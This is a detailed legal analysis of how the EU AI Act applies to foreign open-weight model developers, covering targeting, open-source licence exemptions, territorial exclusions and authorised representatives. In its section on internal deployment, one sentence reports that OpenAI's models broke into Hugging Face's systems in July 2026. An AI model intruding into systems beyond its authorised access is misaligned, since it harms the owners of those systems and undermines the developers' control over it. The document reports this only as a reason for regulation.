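B's best reply is that the reach of EU law often depends on whether a foreign business aimed its activity at Europe. Under Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020, a product for sale online counts as available on the EU market "if the offer is targeted at end users in the Union", which requires the seller to direct its activities to a member state in some way. The Blue Guide adds that it is not enough for a website to be accessible from a member state, and that authorities should consider factors such as delivery areas, languages and means of payment.

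The Court of Justice worked out what directing an activity means in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two joined cases about where consumers and traders can sue each other. Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, had booked a voyage on a cargo ship with a German company and wanted his money back because the ship did not match the description he had seen. Hotel Alpenhof, in Austria, was suing a German guest who had found it on the internet and left without paying. The Court held that a trader does not direct its activity to a country merely because people there can open its website. Signs that it does include:

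- the international nature of the business, or a mention of customers from other countries;
- a language or currency that is not usual in the trader's own country, or a phone number with an international code;
- a neutral domain such as .com, or paid search advertising to attract foreign customers.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a trade mark case, the Court reasoned that if access to a website were enough, EU law would apply to sites that obviously targeted only people outside the EU. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, takes a similar position on foreign companies. Under its recital 23, an accessible website does not by itself show that a company intends to offer goods or services to people in the Union, but using a member state's language or currency for orders may.

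B would say the AI Act should work the same way. Otherwise the words "on the Union market" would add almost nothing to the definition, because any public file is accessible from Europe.

### Does the targeting rule carry over to models?

Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020 doesn't directly apply to B. The regulation covers products under a list of EU laws, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems. For providers of general-purpose models, the Act applies only the regulation's article on procedural rights, which suggests that lawmakers considered the regulation and chose not to apply the rest. Article 6 also concerns products "offered for sale", and B doesn't sell anything.

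Even if applied by analogy, the rule would help B less than it seems to. It treats a targeted offer as market supply before anyone has bought the product, so that authorities can act on a web listing early. A product offered without targeting the EU may still be on the market there once Europeans have received it. The Blue Guide regards physical delivery to someone in the EU who ordered online as conclusive evidence that a product is on the market there, and a download in Stockholm looks much like a delivery.

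B's conduct seems less deliberate than a shop's when it sends a parcel to Stockholm. The shop has read the address and decided to send the parcel, whereas the hub sends B's files automatically and B may never learn who received them. But B chose a hub with users all over the world, and had good reason to expect that some of them would be European.

The case law on targeting comes from statutes that contain words such as "directs" or "offering", which the AI Act's definition of market placement does not. Where a statute lacks such words, the Court has not always required targeting. In *Hejduk* (2015), an Austrian photographer sued a German company in Austria for using her photographs on its website. The Court let the Austrian court hear the claim because people could open the site in Austria, although the company had not directed it there. But the Austrian court could award damages only for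 harm in Austria, and the case was about which court could hear the claim, so it isn't a direct precedent for B either.

A court seems more likely than not to find that an unrestricted upload to a global hub reaches the EU market once people there have downloaded the model. The exemption for foreign open-source providers and the absence of an importer both support this, and downloads in Europe make the case considerably stronger than access alone would. The Commission also lets developers opt out by clearly excluding the EU, which implies that a worldwide release includes it by default. But B would have a serious argument against this, particularly if hardly anyone in Europe had downloaded the model.

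Some facts would help the Commission even if the Court did require targeting. B's English documentation and its choice of an American hub suggest that it wanted users outside Korea, though not specifically in Europe. A model page that reports scores on Polish and German tests is better evidence of targeting Europe, and so is a blog post naming a French company that uses the model. A developer that wants to rely on the targeting argument should therefore check what its staff have written about European users.

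The Commission's guidelines don't bind judges, who have had little opportunity to test its reading of market placement. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, and EU courts usually take more than a year to decide challenges to its decisions.

### A lab that earns nothing

Free supply can be commercial, so B's lack of income isn't decisive. The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and suggests considering how regularly the goods are supplied, what kind of goods they are and what the supplier intends. A nonprofit can meet this definition, though charities and hobbyists who occasionally give something away generally don't.

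Recital 103 does not help B, because it concerns monetisation. Monetisation determines whether a developer loses the benefits that the Act gives to open-source releases, which is a separate question from whether the developer acts commercially. The recital treats an AI component as monetised if the developer charges for it, sells related support or uses people's personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Making the component available in an open repository should not, "in itself", count as monetisation. If every release without monetisation were non-commercial, those models would never be on the market and their developers would not need an exemption.

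The recital somewhat supports B, because it shows that lawmakers did not regard an upload alone as evidence of a business. The Commission would need to look at who B is and why it publishes models. A startup that gives away a model to attract investors, recruits or future customers is acting in a business context even if it has no sales yet. A company that sells other products would find it even harder to claim that its free model was a hobby.

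A university group that publishes one model with a research paper has a much better argument that it has not placed the model on the EU market. The Commission seems to partly agree. When it drafted the guidelines, it proposed 10^22 training operations as the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model, then raised the figure to 10^23. It explained that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained its examples of smaller models only for research, and that these were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

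A developer cannot take a model outside the Act just by calling it research. Article 2(6) excludes only models developed and put into service purely for scientific research, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the exclusion no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights in a way that counts as placing the model on the market.

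It is also harder to argue that the developer of a very large model is a hobbyist. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 5.6 million chip-hours needed to reach the systemic-risk threshold would cost about $11 million. Few people spend that much without a business reason, but a government or a philanthropist might. Public authorities can be providers too, so a state laboratory isn't automatically exempt. The answer would again depend on whether it publishes in a business context.

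### When someone else brings the model into Europe

A developer that does not offer its model in the EU can still become a provider through another company's product. The Commission gives the example of a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to a company that builds it into an AI system and sells the system in the EU. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the system is. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the company that built the system becomes the provider.

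Suppose B publishes its weights only on a Korean website that blocks European visitors, with no restrictions in the licence. A firm in Singapore downloads them, builds an assistant for hotel receptionists and sells it in Spain. In the Commission's view, B becomes a provider on the day of that sale, even if B does not know that the Singaporean firm exists.

The Commission's stated aim is to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the Union complies with the Act, but the legal basis for this is limited. Recital 97 says that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider puts it into the provider's own AI system and makes that system available. In the Spanish example, someone other than the provider built the system. The definition in Article 3(3) requires the provider to place the model on the market, but the Singaporean firm was the one that acted on the Union market.

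Product law would usually produce a different result. Under the Blue Guide, a European manufacturer that puts a foreign switch in its lamp is responsible for the whole lamp, though it may rely on the switch maker's tests. The AI Act has separate duties for the company that sells the finished system, but they don't include the safety testing that the Act requires of a systemic-risk model, and a small firm in Singapore probably couldn't do that testing anyway. The Commission's interpretation therefore makes practical sense, since only B knows how it trained the model.

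Some duties, such as appointing a representative, apply before placement, but B cannot know in advance when a stranger will sell a system in Europe. B could reasonably argue that the Commission should not penalise it for missing a deadline it could not have known about. A court might well accept that argument for the period before B learns of the sale, but still require B to comply afterwards. This part of the guidelines seems more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the example about hubs.

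### Mirrors, Chinese hubs and torrents

If B has already uploaded its model to Hugging Face, someone else who copies it into another repository doesn't become its provider, because they didn't develop the model and B's upload was its first supply. Renaming the copy doesn't change this. The Act makes someone who puts their own name on a high-risk AI system its provider, but it has no equivalent rule for a renamed model. B keeps its duties, and the person hosting the copy has none as an importer or distributor.

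If a thief posts the weights of a model that its developer never supplied to anyone, neither the thief nor the developer meets the definition of a provider, because the developer hasn't placed the model on the market and the thief hasn't developed it. The developer would still be a provider if it had already offered the model in Europe through an app or API.

Suppose B publishes only on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, with a page written entirely in Chinese. People in Europe can open the page, so B has placed the model on the EU market if access and a few downloads are enough. If the Court required targeting, B would probably win. Someone who downloads the model in Europe is more like a customer who has a shop in Shenzhen post them a radio than a tourist who buys one there and takes it home. Product law does not treat the tourist's purchase as market supply, but it treats the posted radio differently.

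In practice, someone will usually copy the Chinese upload to Hugging Face, perhaps the same day, and Europeans will download that copy. If B's licence allows anyone to redistribute the model, the Commission could argue that B authorised the supply in advance. B would answer that permission to copy isn't the same as supplying Europe. The Commission doesn't address this situation directly, and national courts could reach different outcomes if they had to decide it before the Court of Justice did.

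The position is even less clear if a hosting company in Amsterdam downloads the weights from ModelScope and sells API access to them. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A bare API may not have them, so the rule about systems built outside the EU might not apply. The host is supplying a model on the EU market, but B developed that model and had no dealings with the host. To treat B as the provider, the Commission would have to show that B supplied the model on the EU market by uploading it or by permitting others to redistribute it.

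Developer D, the anonymous group, uses peer-to-peer sharing. The Act's definitions don't require a hub, and the recital's reference to direct download would reasonably cover a torrent (a link for this kind of file sharing). Commercial developers can use this method too. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023 by posting a torrent link. A commercial developer that did the same from Beijing would face the same questions about the Union market as B does.

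With D, the Commission would have difficulty proving the other parts of the definition. It would need evidence of a commercial activity, and volunteers who release one model for fun may not be engaged in one. The provider must also place the model on the market under its own name or trademark. An invented group name probably satisfies that, but weights that circulate with no name attached fit the definition badly. If the Commission did identify the members, it would probably treat whoever coordinated the work as the provider.

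### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the Commission's test, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute is only an indication of such a change. The Commission made this threshold relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

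For example, Kimi K2 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A company that modified it would become the provider of the modified model only after using about a third as many, or 10^24, which is roughly another 5 trillion tokens of training. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. If Moonshot had kept K2's training data secret and no one could estimate the amount, the threshold would fall from about 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which corresponds to about 170 billion tokens. On the Commission's hardware assumptions, 128 H100 chips could perform that many operations in about six days.

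So a developer that publishes little about its training can leave fine-tuners with a much lower threshold, about thirty times lower in this case. Fine-tuners can often avoid this by making an estimate from the number of active parameters and a reasonable range for the token count. They should keep a record of the calculation, since the substitute threshold applies only when they cannot make an estimate. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines unless it gives good reasons not to, so a fine-tuner who stays below the threshold has some protection.

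If a modification crosses the threshold and the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The company that made the change must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for its version. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of so large a change. This implies that the original developer should anticipate smaller changes, at least when it assesses the risks of publishing weights.

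Compute is a poor measure of some dangerous changes, though. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, far below the one-third compute threshold, yet the result may be riskier than a model trained heavily on legal documents. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk and made the modifier a provider. It hasn't said how it would judge such a case. Until it does, people who release "uncensored" versions of a foreign model will probably assume that they have no duties as providers, which is probably true for most of them.

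When customers fine-tune a model through its developer's API, the developer usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission suggests this control may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore be responsible for the result even if the customer chose the data.

### Models that the developer never publishes

The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company runs a model in-house for work that is essential to what it supplies to others or that affects people's rights in the Union. A Chinese online shop could therefore be a provider if it used its own unpublished model to decide which Spanish customers get refunds, even though none of them interacted with the model.

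Under recital 97, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for serving third parties and don't affect people's rights. The Commission infers from this that other internal uses can count as placing a model on the market. The recital's next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", which some readers take to cover internal use of the most capable models as well.

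Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, set out four ways of reading the Act's scope provisions to include internal use, and tested them against objections, including the research exclusions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that what they keep in-house is outside the Act. Andrš wrote this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

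That incident is a good reason to regulate internal models, but the Act's wording is still an obstacle. Supplying something normally means giving it to somebody else. Article 3(11) expressly covers a company's own use of an AI system in the Union, but it does so under the separate concept of putting a system into service, which has no equivalent for models in the Act. The Blue Guide likewise excludes products that manufacturers make for their own use, unless the relevant law covers them. A recital can help a court interpret "supply" but cannot override the word.

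The Commission's position is easier to defend when the model's output reaches customers, as with the Spanish refunds, because the company is at least supplying a service in Europe. It is much harder to defend when a lab in Beijing uses a model only to speed up its own research. Developer B runs no service, so its unpublished models would have no link with the EU market unless they affected people's rights there.

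## Reading the licence for the open-source exemption and excluded territories

If uploading weights places them on the EU market, the developer's licence largely determines which duties follow. A developer can use the licence to grant everyone broad rights and claim the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, as Developer B might. Or, like Developer C, it can refuse permission in Europe and argue that it never supplied the market there.

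### The conditions for the exemption

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act exempt a provider from some duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, does not monetise it, and publishes the weights together with information on the architecture and how to use the model. The monetisation condition comes from recital 103 and isn't in the articles, so a developer that fails only that condition has some room to argue that it still qualifies.

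The European Commission reads "free and open-source" fairly strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use and change the model, and pass it on with or without changes. A developer that withholds any of these rights loses the exemption. The developer may ask for credit, and may require people who redistribute the model to keep the same or similar terms. It may not limit the model to research, demand separate licences for particular commercial uses or restrict use above a certain number of users. It may verify who is downloading the model, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by country of origin.

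The Commission accepts licence terms that forbid dangerous uses, if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is stricter and doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use. A licence can therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption even if many programmers wouldn't call it open source.

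Monetisation covers more than charging for the model. Recital 103 mentions paid support and the use of personal data. The European Commission also includes licences that are free for academics but require payment above a certain scale, and models available only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertising. Optional extras don't count, so a lab can sell API access to a model it also gives away, or charge for a premium version, as long as the free one remains fully usable.

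The usage information must cover at least what the model takes in and produces, what it can and can't do, and what a company needs to build it into a system. A lab that uploads the weights with no explanation would fail this condition even with a generous licence.

### The duties that remain

An exempt provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, or prepare information for companies that build on its model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that answers to the authorities on its behalf.

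A developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption still has to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission explains that an open licence and public weights reveal little about training data, so the usual reason for the exemption, that an open model is already transparent, doesn't apply to these duties. Under the Commission's template, the summary includes the largest web domains that the developer scraped.

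Chinese developers have mostly not published these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for them when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 and could find only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Some of the missing summaries may concern older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to publish. That later deadline can't explain why there is no summary for DeepSeek V4, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in April 2026. In the model's technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) states that it trained on public internet data and on data licensed from third parties, but it names no website or dataset, which falls well short of what the template requires.

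The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright compliance, safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies that received them. An open-source developer could receive the copyright questions even if it is not required to do safety testing.

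### Training done outside Europe

A 2019 EU directive lets copyright owners opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. The AI Act requires each provider's copyright policy to identify and respect those opt-outs. Recital 106 applies this to every provider on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" took place. Its stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules.

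Japanese law, for example, generally lets developers copy works for machine learning even if the owner objects. A Tokyo lab could train a model this way without breaking Japanese law, then upload it, and Europeans could download it. According to the recital, the lab's copyright policy should still have respected European opt-outs, which is an example of what Scott calls territorial extension.

The lab could reasonably reply that Article 53(1)(c) asks for a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not ordinarily govern copying on a server in Tokyo. On that reading, the policy has nothing to comply with, and a recital can't create a duty that the article lacks. But the article specifically mentions the opt-outs, and most of the large developers train outside Europe, so the duty would achieve very little if it covered only copying inside the EU. The Court of Justice seems more likely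 to follow the recital, though this is one of the more contestable parts of the Act's reach.

Even on the broad reading, a European novelist couldn't use recital 106 to sue the Tokyo lab, because only the Commission can enforce this duty. The duty is also hard to meet late, because a lab that ignored opt-outs when it collected its data can write a better policy for the next model but can't easily remove the works from the current one. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission does not expect providers to retrain if that would be impossible or disproportionate and they disclose and justify the gap. It gives no such assurance for newer models.

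### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

Publishing the weights and explaining how to use them gives outsiders much of what the documentation duties are meant to provide, but it does much less for safety. Anyone with enough chips can download K3 and test it, but the files don't show which dangerous abilities Moonshot looked for, what it found or how it would respond to an incident. Mistakes are also harder to correct once the weights are public. The Act therefore doesn't extend the open-source exemption to systemic-risk models, so their providers must supply the full documentation and have a representative, as well as meet the safety duties.

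A model carries the extra duties as soon as it passes 10^25 training operations, even if the Commission makes no decision and the developer never notifies anyone. Below that threshold, the duties begin when the Commission tells the developer that it has designated the model, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation could be particularly awkward for an open-weight developer. A company that doesn't want the duties can stop offering a closed model in Europe, but deleting an open model from a hub leaves existing copies in use.

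The Commission does not appear to have designated any foreign open-weight model so far. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets. Its July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), named no designated model. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the rules on designation criteria had moved down the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document. This doesn't help Moonshot much, because K3 probably exceeds the threshold and needs no designation, but it matters more to developers whose models fall slightly below the threshold.

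### Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, with one change. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Commission disapproves of conditions that depend on the number of users, but the example it gives is a requirement to get a further licence. A requirement to display a name is closer to attribution, which the Commission allows. K2 probably qualifies for the exemption, and its estimated training compute is well below the systemic-risk threshold.

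K3 does not qualify for the open-source exemption because its licence requires hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million. This requirement doesn't cover internal use, finished products that contain the model, or access through Moonshot's certified partners. Nearly everyone except these hosting businesses may use K3 freely, but the Commission lists separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a licence.

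Moonshot's terms also look like monetisation. The Commission treats payment for use above a certain scale as monetisation, and the magazine Open Source For You reported that these agreements can give Moonshot up to 30% of a host's revenue. The newsletter Interconnected called the clause's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Willison noticed that Moonshot itself consistently describes K3 as "open weight" and never as open source.

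DeepSeek published V4 under the unmodified MIT licence, which allows any use, modification or resale as long as users keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also sells API access, but this isn't monetisation because it is optional and the weights are free. The documentation describes the architecture, parameter count and intended uses, and refers readers to Hugging Face for hardware requirements. It has little on the model's limitations, which are part of the Commission's minimum for documentation, but DeepSeek could easily add them.

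The headings in DeepSeek's document closely match those of the model documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, including "Technical means for model integration". DeepSeek also calls V4 "a general-purpose AI model" and the MIT licence "a free and open-source license", both phrases from the Act. DeepSeek seems to have written the document at least partly for European regulators. That supports its claim to the exemption but would make it harder to argue that it never had the EU market in mind.

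The remaining question is whether V4's training compute reaches the systemic-risk threshold. By the Commission's formula, the larger version, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 34 trillion training tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash after about 130 trillion. Flash is therefore very likely to be exempt, but Pro could be above or below the threshold, particularly after reinforcement learning.

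Alibaba uses different licences for different sizes of its Qwen models. It released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, another standard permissive licence. The much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T, an open version of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, has a custom licence. According to the technology site eWeek (2026), businesses that sell model access or an AI work assistant need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months. An older licence, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement*, required commercial users to ask for permission if they had more than 100 million monthly users. Either condition would disqualify a model from the open-source exemption.

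The large Qwen model fails to qualify for the open-source exemption because of its licence, not its public documentation, which is quite detailed. Qwen publishes the number of layers, the number of experts and how many each token uses, along with instructions for running the model. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Even with a fully open-source licence, Alibaba would still have to publish a summary of the training data.

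| Model | Licence | Free and open-source under the guidelines? | Above 10^25? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | MIT with a display duty for very large products | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | Custom; larger hosts need an agreement | No | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | MIT | Yes | Very unlikely | Very likely |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Yes | Unclear | Only if below the threshold |
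| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Unlikely | Probably |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Custom; larger hosts need a licence | No | Probably | No |

eWeek describes Alibaba's small free model as a way to attract developers who may later pay for the large one. That doesn't cost the small model its exemption, because the Commission allows premium versions. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase global dependence, whose "monetization phase has begun". Whatever the strategy, charging for the best models has almost no regulatory cost in the EU. K3 and the large Qwen model would probably have lost the exemption anyway, because of their compute.

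### Licences that exclude Europe

The Chinese technology group Tencent has taken the other route with its Hunyuan models, which generate text, images, video and 3D objects. The licence that Tencent (2025) attached to Hunyuan Image 3.0 begins with a statement, in capital letters, that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent's licences for a video model in December 2024 and a 3D model in January 2025 open with the same sentence. The terms also prohibit using the model's output in the excluded places, so on paper an advertising agency in Paris can't show a clip that a colleague made with Hunyuan in New York.

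Tencent doesn't explain in that opening sentence why it chose those three places. The AI Act can't be the whole reason, because the UK has no comparable law. Data protection or copyright may also have mattered.

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, give no rights in the multimodal versions to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. The terms exempt end users of products that contain the models, so an American company may build an assistant on Llama 4 and sell it to people in Spain.

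By contrast, Moonshot's K3 licence requires users to comply with applicable laws but doesn't exclude any territory.

### Who takes on the duties

Under paragraph 59 of the guidelines, if a developer has excluded its model from the EU, a company that brings a system containing the model into the EU becomes the model's provider in the developer's place. The European Commission requires the developer to have excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems meant for the EU.

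Suppose the Singaporean firm that sells an assistant for hotel receptionists in Spain builds it on a model from Developer C. The firm now has to write a copyright policy and a training summary for a model it didn't train. Because the licence isn't open source, the firm can't claim the open-source exemption, so it also has to provide technical documentation and, being in Singapore, appoint a representative in the EU. If the model has systemic risk, the firm also has to test it for dangerous abilities. Few small firms could do all this without C's help, and C has no obvious reason to help.

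A sensible firm would choose another model. The exclusion can therefore keep a model out of commercial products in Europe even if C never enforces it, because it moves the duties to a company with European customers and business to lose.

Meta's exclusion probably isn't broad enough to shift those duties. It limits who may receive the model but deliberately lets finished products reach people in Europe, and the Commission expects an exclusion to cover those products too. If the Singaporean firm used Llama 4, Meta would probably remain the provider.

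The Commission's rule is open to challenge because Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the Singaporean firm did neither. The firm could argue that the Commission has invented a new kind of provider. If a court agreed, a valid exclusion would leave nobody responsible for the model, which is the result the Commission wanted to avoid. To prevent that, the judges might take a stricter view of what counts as an exclusion.

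### Whether the words are enough

Paragraph 59 also leaves a gap, since it covers models that reach Europe inside someone else's system but not a French company that downloads C's weights directly from Hugging Face. When a developer first makes a model available to another company on the EU market, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider and mentions no exception for territorial exclusions.

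C would rely on the Act's definition of making a model available, which the Commission refers to in a footnote. The definition covers supplying a model "for distribution or use on the Union market", and C's licence forbids that. The text supports this argument, but the fact that the French company has the files weakens it.

Tencent's sentence is very clear on its own, but the company's conduct is less clear. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of open models, directs readers of its *Hunyuan* page to the text model's weights on Hugging Face. In the notice on one of its image models, Tencent begins by saying that it is pleased to support "the open source community". In a November 2025 press release, it said that its open 3D models had earned "worldwide acclaim and popularity among developers and creators". None of this withdraws the exclusion, but a reader who saw only the notice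 and the press release would assume that the models were available to everyone.

European users seem to find it confusing too. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video software, Arunderan wrote from the EU that they weren't sure they were allowed to use Tencent's video model at all. They asked whether they could post clips on YouTube or sell them, and mentioned a rumour that someone had taken down a Hunyuan video because of the licence. One forum post proves little, but it shows an exclusion discouraging use through uncertainty while the files remain available.

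An online shop that announces "no delivery to the EU" but ships orders to Lyon has not really excluded the EU, and an authority would look at where it ships. C doesn't send out the copies itself, but it knows that the hub delivers them to Europe regardless of the licence.

The most defensible reading of "clear and unequivocal" is probably that a written exclusion is necessary and creates a presumption in the developer's favour, which its conduct can undo. A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion should repeat it on the model page, since many people never open the licence file. It could also require users to request access, and refuse requests from the EU. Meta already requires access requests for its Llama files on Hugging Face and asks users for their country. These steps would show that the developer meant the exclusion, though they wouldn't stop someone who gives a false address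 or downloads the model from a mirror. Someone has already re-uploaded Hunyuan 3D 2.0 from another Hugging Face account.

The exclusion also covers only what the licence covers. If Tencent offers the same model to Europeans through a website or API, it has placed the model on the EU market, whatever the weights licence states. This is a realistic possibility, because Tencent announced the "global launch" of a 3D creation service in November 2025. A model that produces only 3D objects may not be general-purpose, because the Commission's rule of thumb mentions language, images and video, but the same problem would arise with Tencent's text, image and video models.

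### Whether the developer would enforce the exclusion

Suppose C learns that a company in Munich is running its model. To stop the company, C would probably have to sue for copyright infringement, and the first dispute would be about whether anyone owns copyright in weights. Weights come from automated training, while copyright generally protects human creative choices. The EU has a separate right for those who invest in databases, but it mainly protects people and companies based in the EU. Trade secret law doesn't help either, because C published the files.

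Tencent's licence binds people who click to accept it or use the model, but it also states that it doesn't apply in the EU. A German user could therefore answer a contract claim by saying there is no agreement to breach. That would leave the user without permission, so the case would again depend on copyright.

C also has little reason to sue. Labs publish weights so that many people will use them, and a lawsuit in Munich would cost money, annoy developers elsewhere and bring C to the attention of European authorities. Tencent doesn't appear to have sued any European user over the exclusion.

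A failure to sue shouldn't by itself cancel an exclusion. The Commission asks whether the developer has excluded the EU market, not whether it polices every user, and copyright owners often ignore small infringements. But if C helps the Munich company with technical problems, lists it as a partner or takes a share of its revenue, C would in practice be supplying the European market.

### Choosing between the two routes

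C cannot fall back on the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU withholds one of the rights that a free and open-source licence must grant. The European Commission also objects to discrimination by country of origin even when a provider is only checking who is downloading, so it is very unlikely to accept an outright refusal.

Suppose that B and C each publish a model below the systemic-risk threshold. B uses a permissive licence and owes only a copyright policy and a training summary. C's licence excludes Europe, and if that exclusion holds, C owes nothing. If a court decides that C placed the model on the EU market anyway, C owes B's two duties plus full technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a representative in the EU. Excluding Europe is therefore risky, and a small lab is probably safer using a permissive licence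 and meeting the two duties.

Above the threshold, B loses the exemption too, so C is no worse off than B if the exclusion fails and avoids the safety duties altogether if it succeeds. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to exclude Europe on paper for their most capable models, whose weights Europeans are also most likely to download anyway.

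## Appointing an authorised representative, and checking that one exists

Article 54 of the AI Act normally requires a foreign developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to appoint an authorised representative there. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 omnibus left this article unchanged. DeepSeek very likely doesn't need a representative for V4-Flash because of the open-source exemption, but Moonshot needs one for K3.

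### Signing the mandate before release

The Act requires no licence, technical qualification, insurance or minimum capital, so the representative could be a law firm, a specialist company or the developer's own European subsidiary. It must be established in the EU, so a London firm with no EU office would not qualify. One representative in any member state covers the whole EU.

Under Article 3(5), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text, a developer's authorised representative must have "received and accepted a written mandate". Naming a law firm on the developer's website is not enough. The mandate must empower the representative to check the developer's compliance, keep its documents, give information to the AI Office and cooperate with the authorities. It must also let the authorities write to the representative "in addition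 to or instead of the provider".

The developer has to appoint its representative before it places the model on the market. If Moonshot's app or API was available in Europe when K3 launched, a mandate signed eleven days later for the upload of the weights came too late.

Article 54's deadline doesn't work for a developer that loses the exemption after release. Suppose Developer B publishes a model under a permissive licence and the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk a year later. B now needs a representative, but the deadline for appointing one was before release. The sensible reading is that B must appoint one promptly after the designation.

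### Documents and questions

The developer must enable its representative to do the job, which in practice means sharing a lot of material. The representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and that the developer has met all its other obligations, including the safety duties if the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption among the topics the documentation covers. In a January 2025 note for the law firm Taylor Wessing, Friedl noted that the checks can require access to a wide range of internal documents.

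The checks could range from confirming that the documentation exists, which takes an afternoon, to verifying that a lab has properly tested a frontier model, which sounds more like an audit. A small firm can't repeat Moonshot's safety tests, but it can read the test reports, notice that there is no copyright policy and ask why. That is probably about as much as an authority could reasonably expect.

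The representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, which for K3 means until July 2036. Many AI companies, and some of the firms that offer to represent them, are less than ten years old. For high-risk AI systems, Article 18 requires member states to decide what happens to the files if a representative goes bankrupt. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, so it would be prudent for the mandate to specify who takes over the files if the arrangement ends.

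When the AI Office sends a reasoned request, the representative must provide whatever is needed to demonstrate compliance. Representatives can also submit documents through EU SEND, a secure file transfer platform, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list notifications of systemic risk and reports of serious incidents among them. The duty to cooperate extends to products that other companies build on the model, so a Spanish authority investigating a recruitment tool built on K3 could question Moonshot's representative.

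### The duty to resign

A representative that "considers or has reason to consider" that the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately give the AI Office its reasons. Because "has reason to consider" is enough, a representative can't protect itself by not reading the files. Article 54 sets no minimum level of seriousness, so on a literal reading even a late training summary would require the representative to resign. Most representatives would presumably ask the developer to fix a small problem first, and the AI Office seems unlikely to object.

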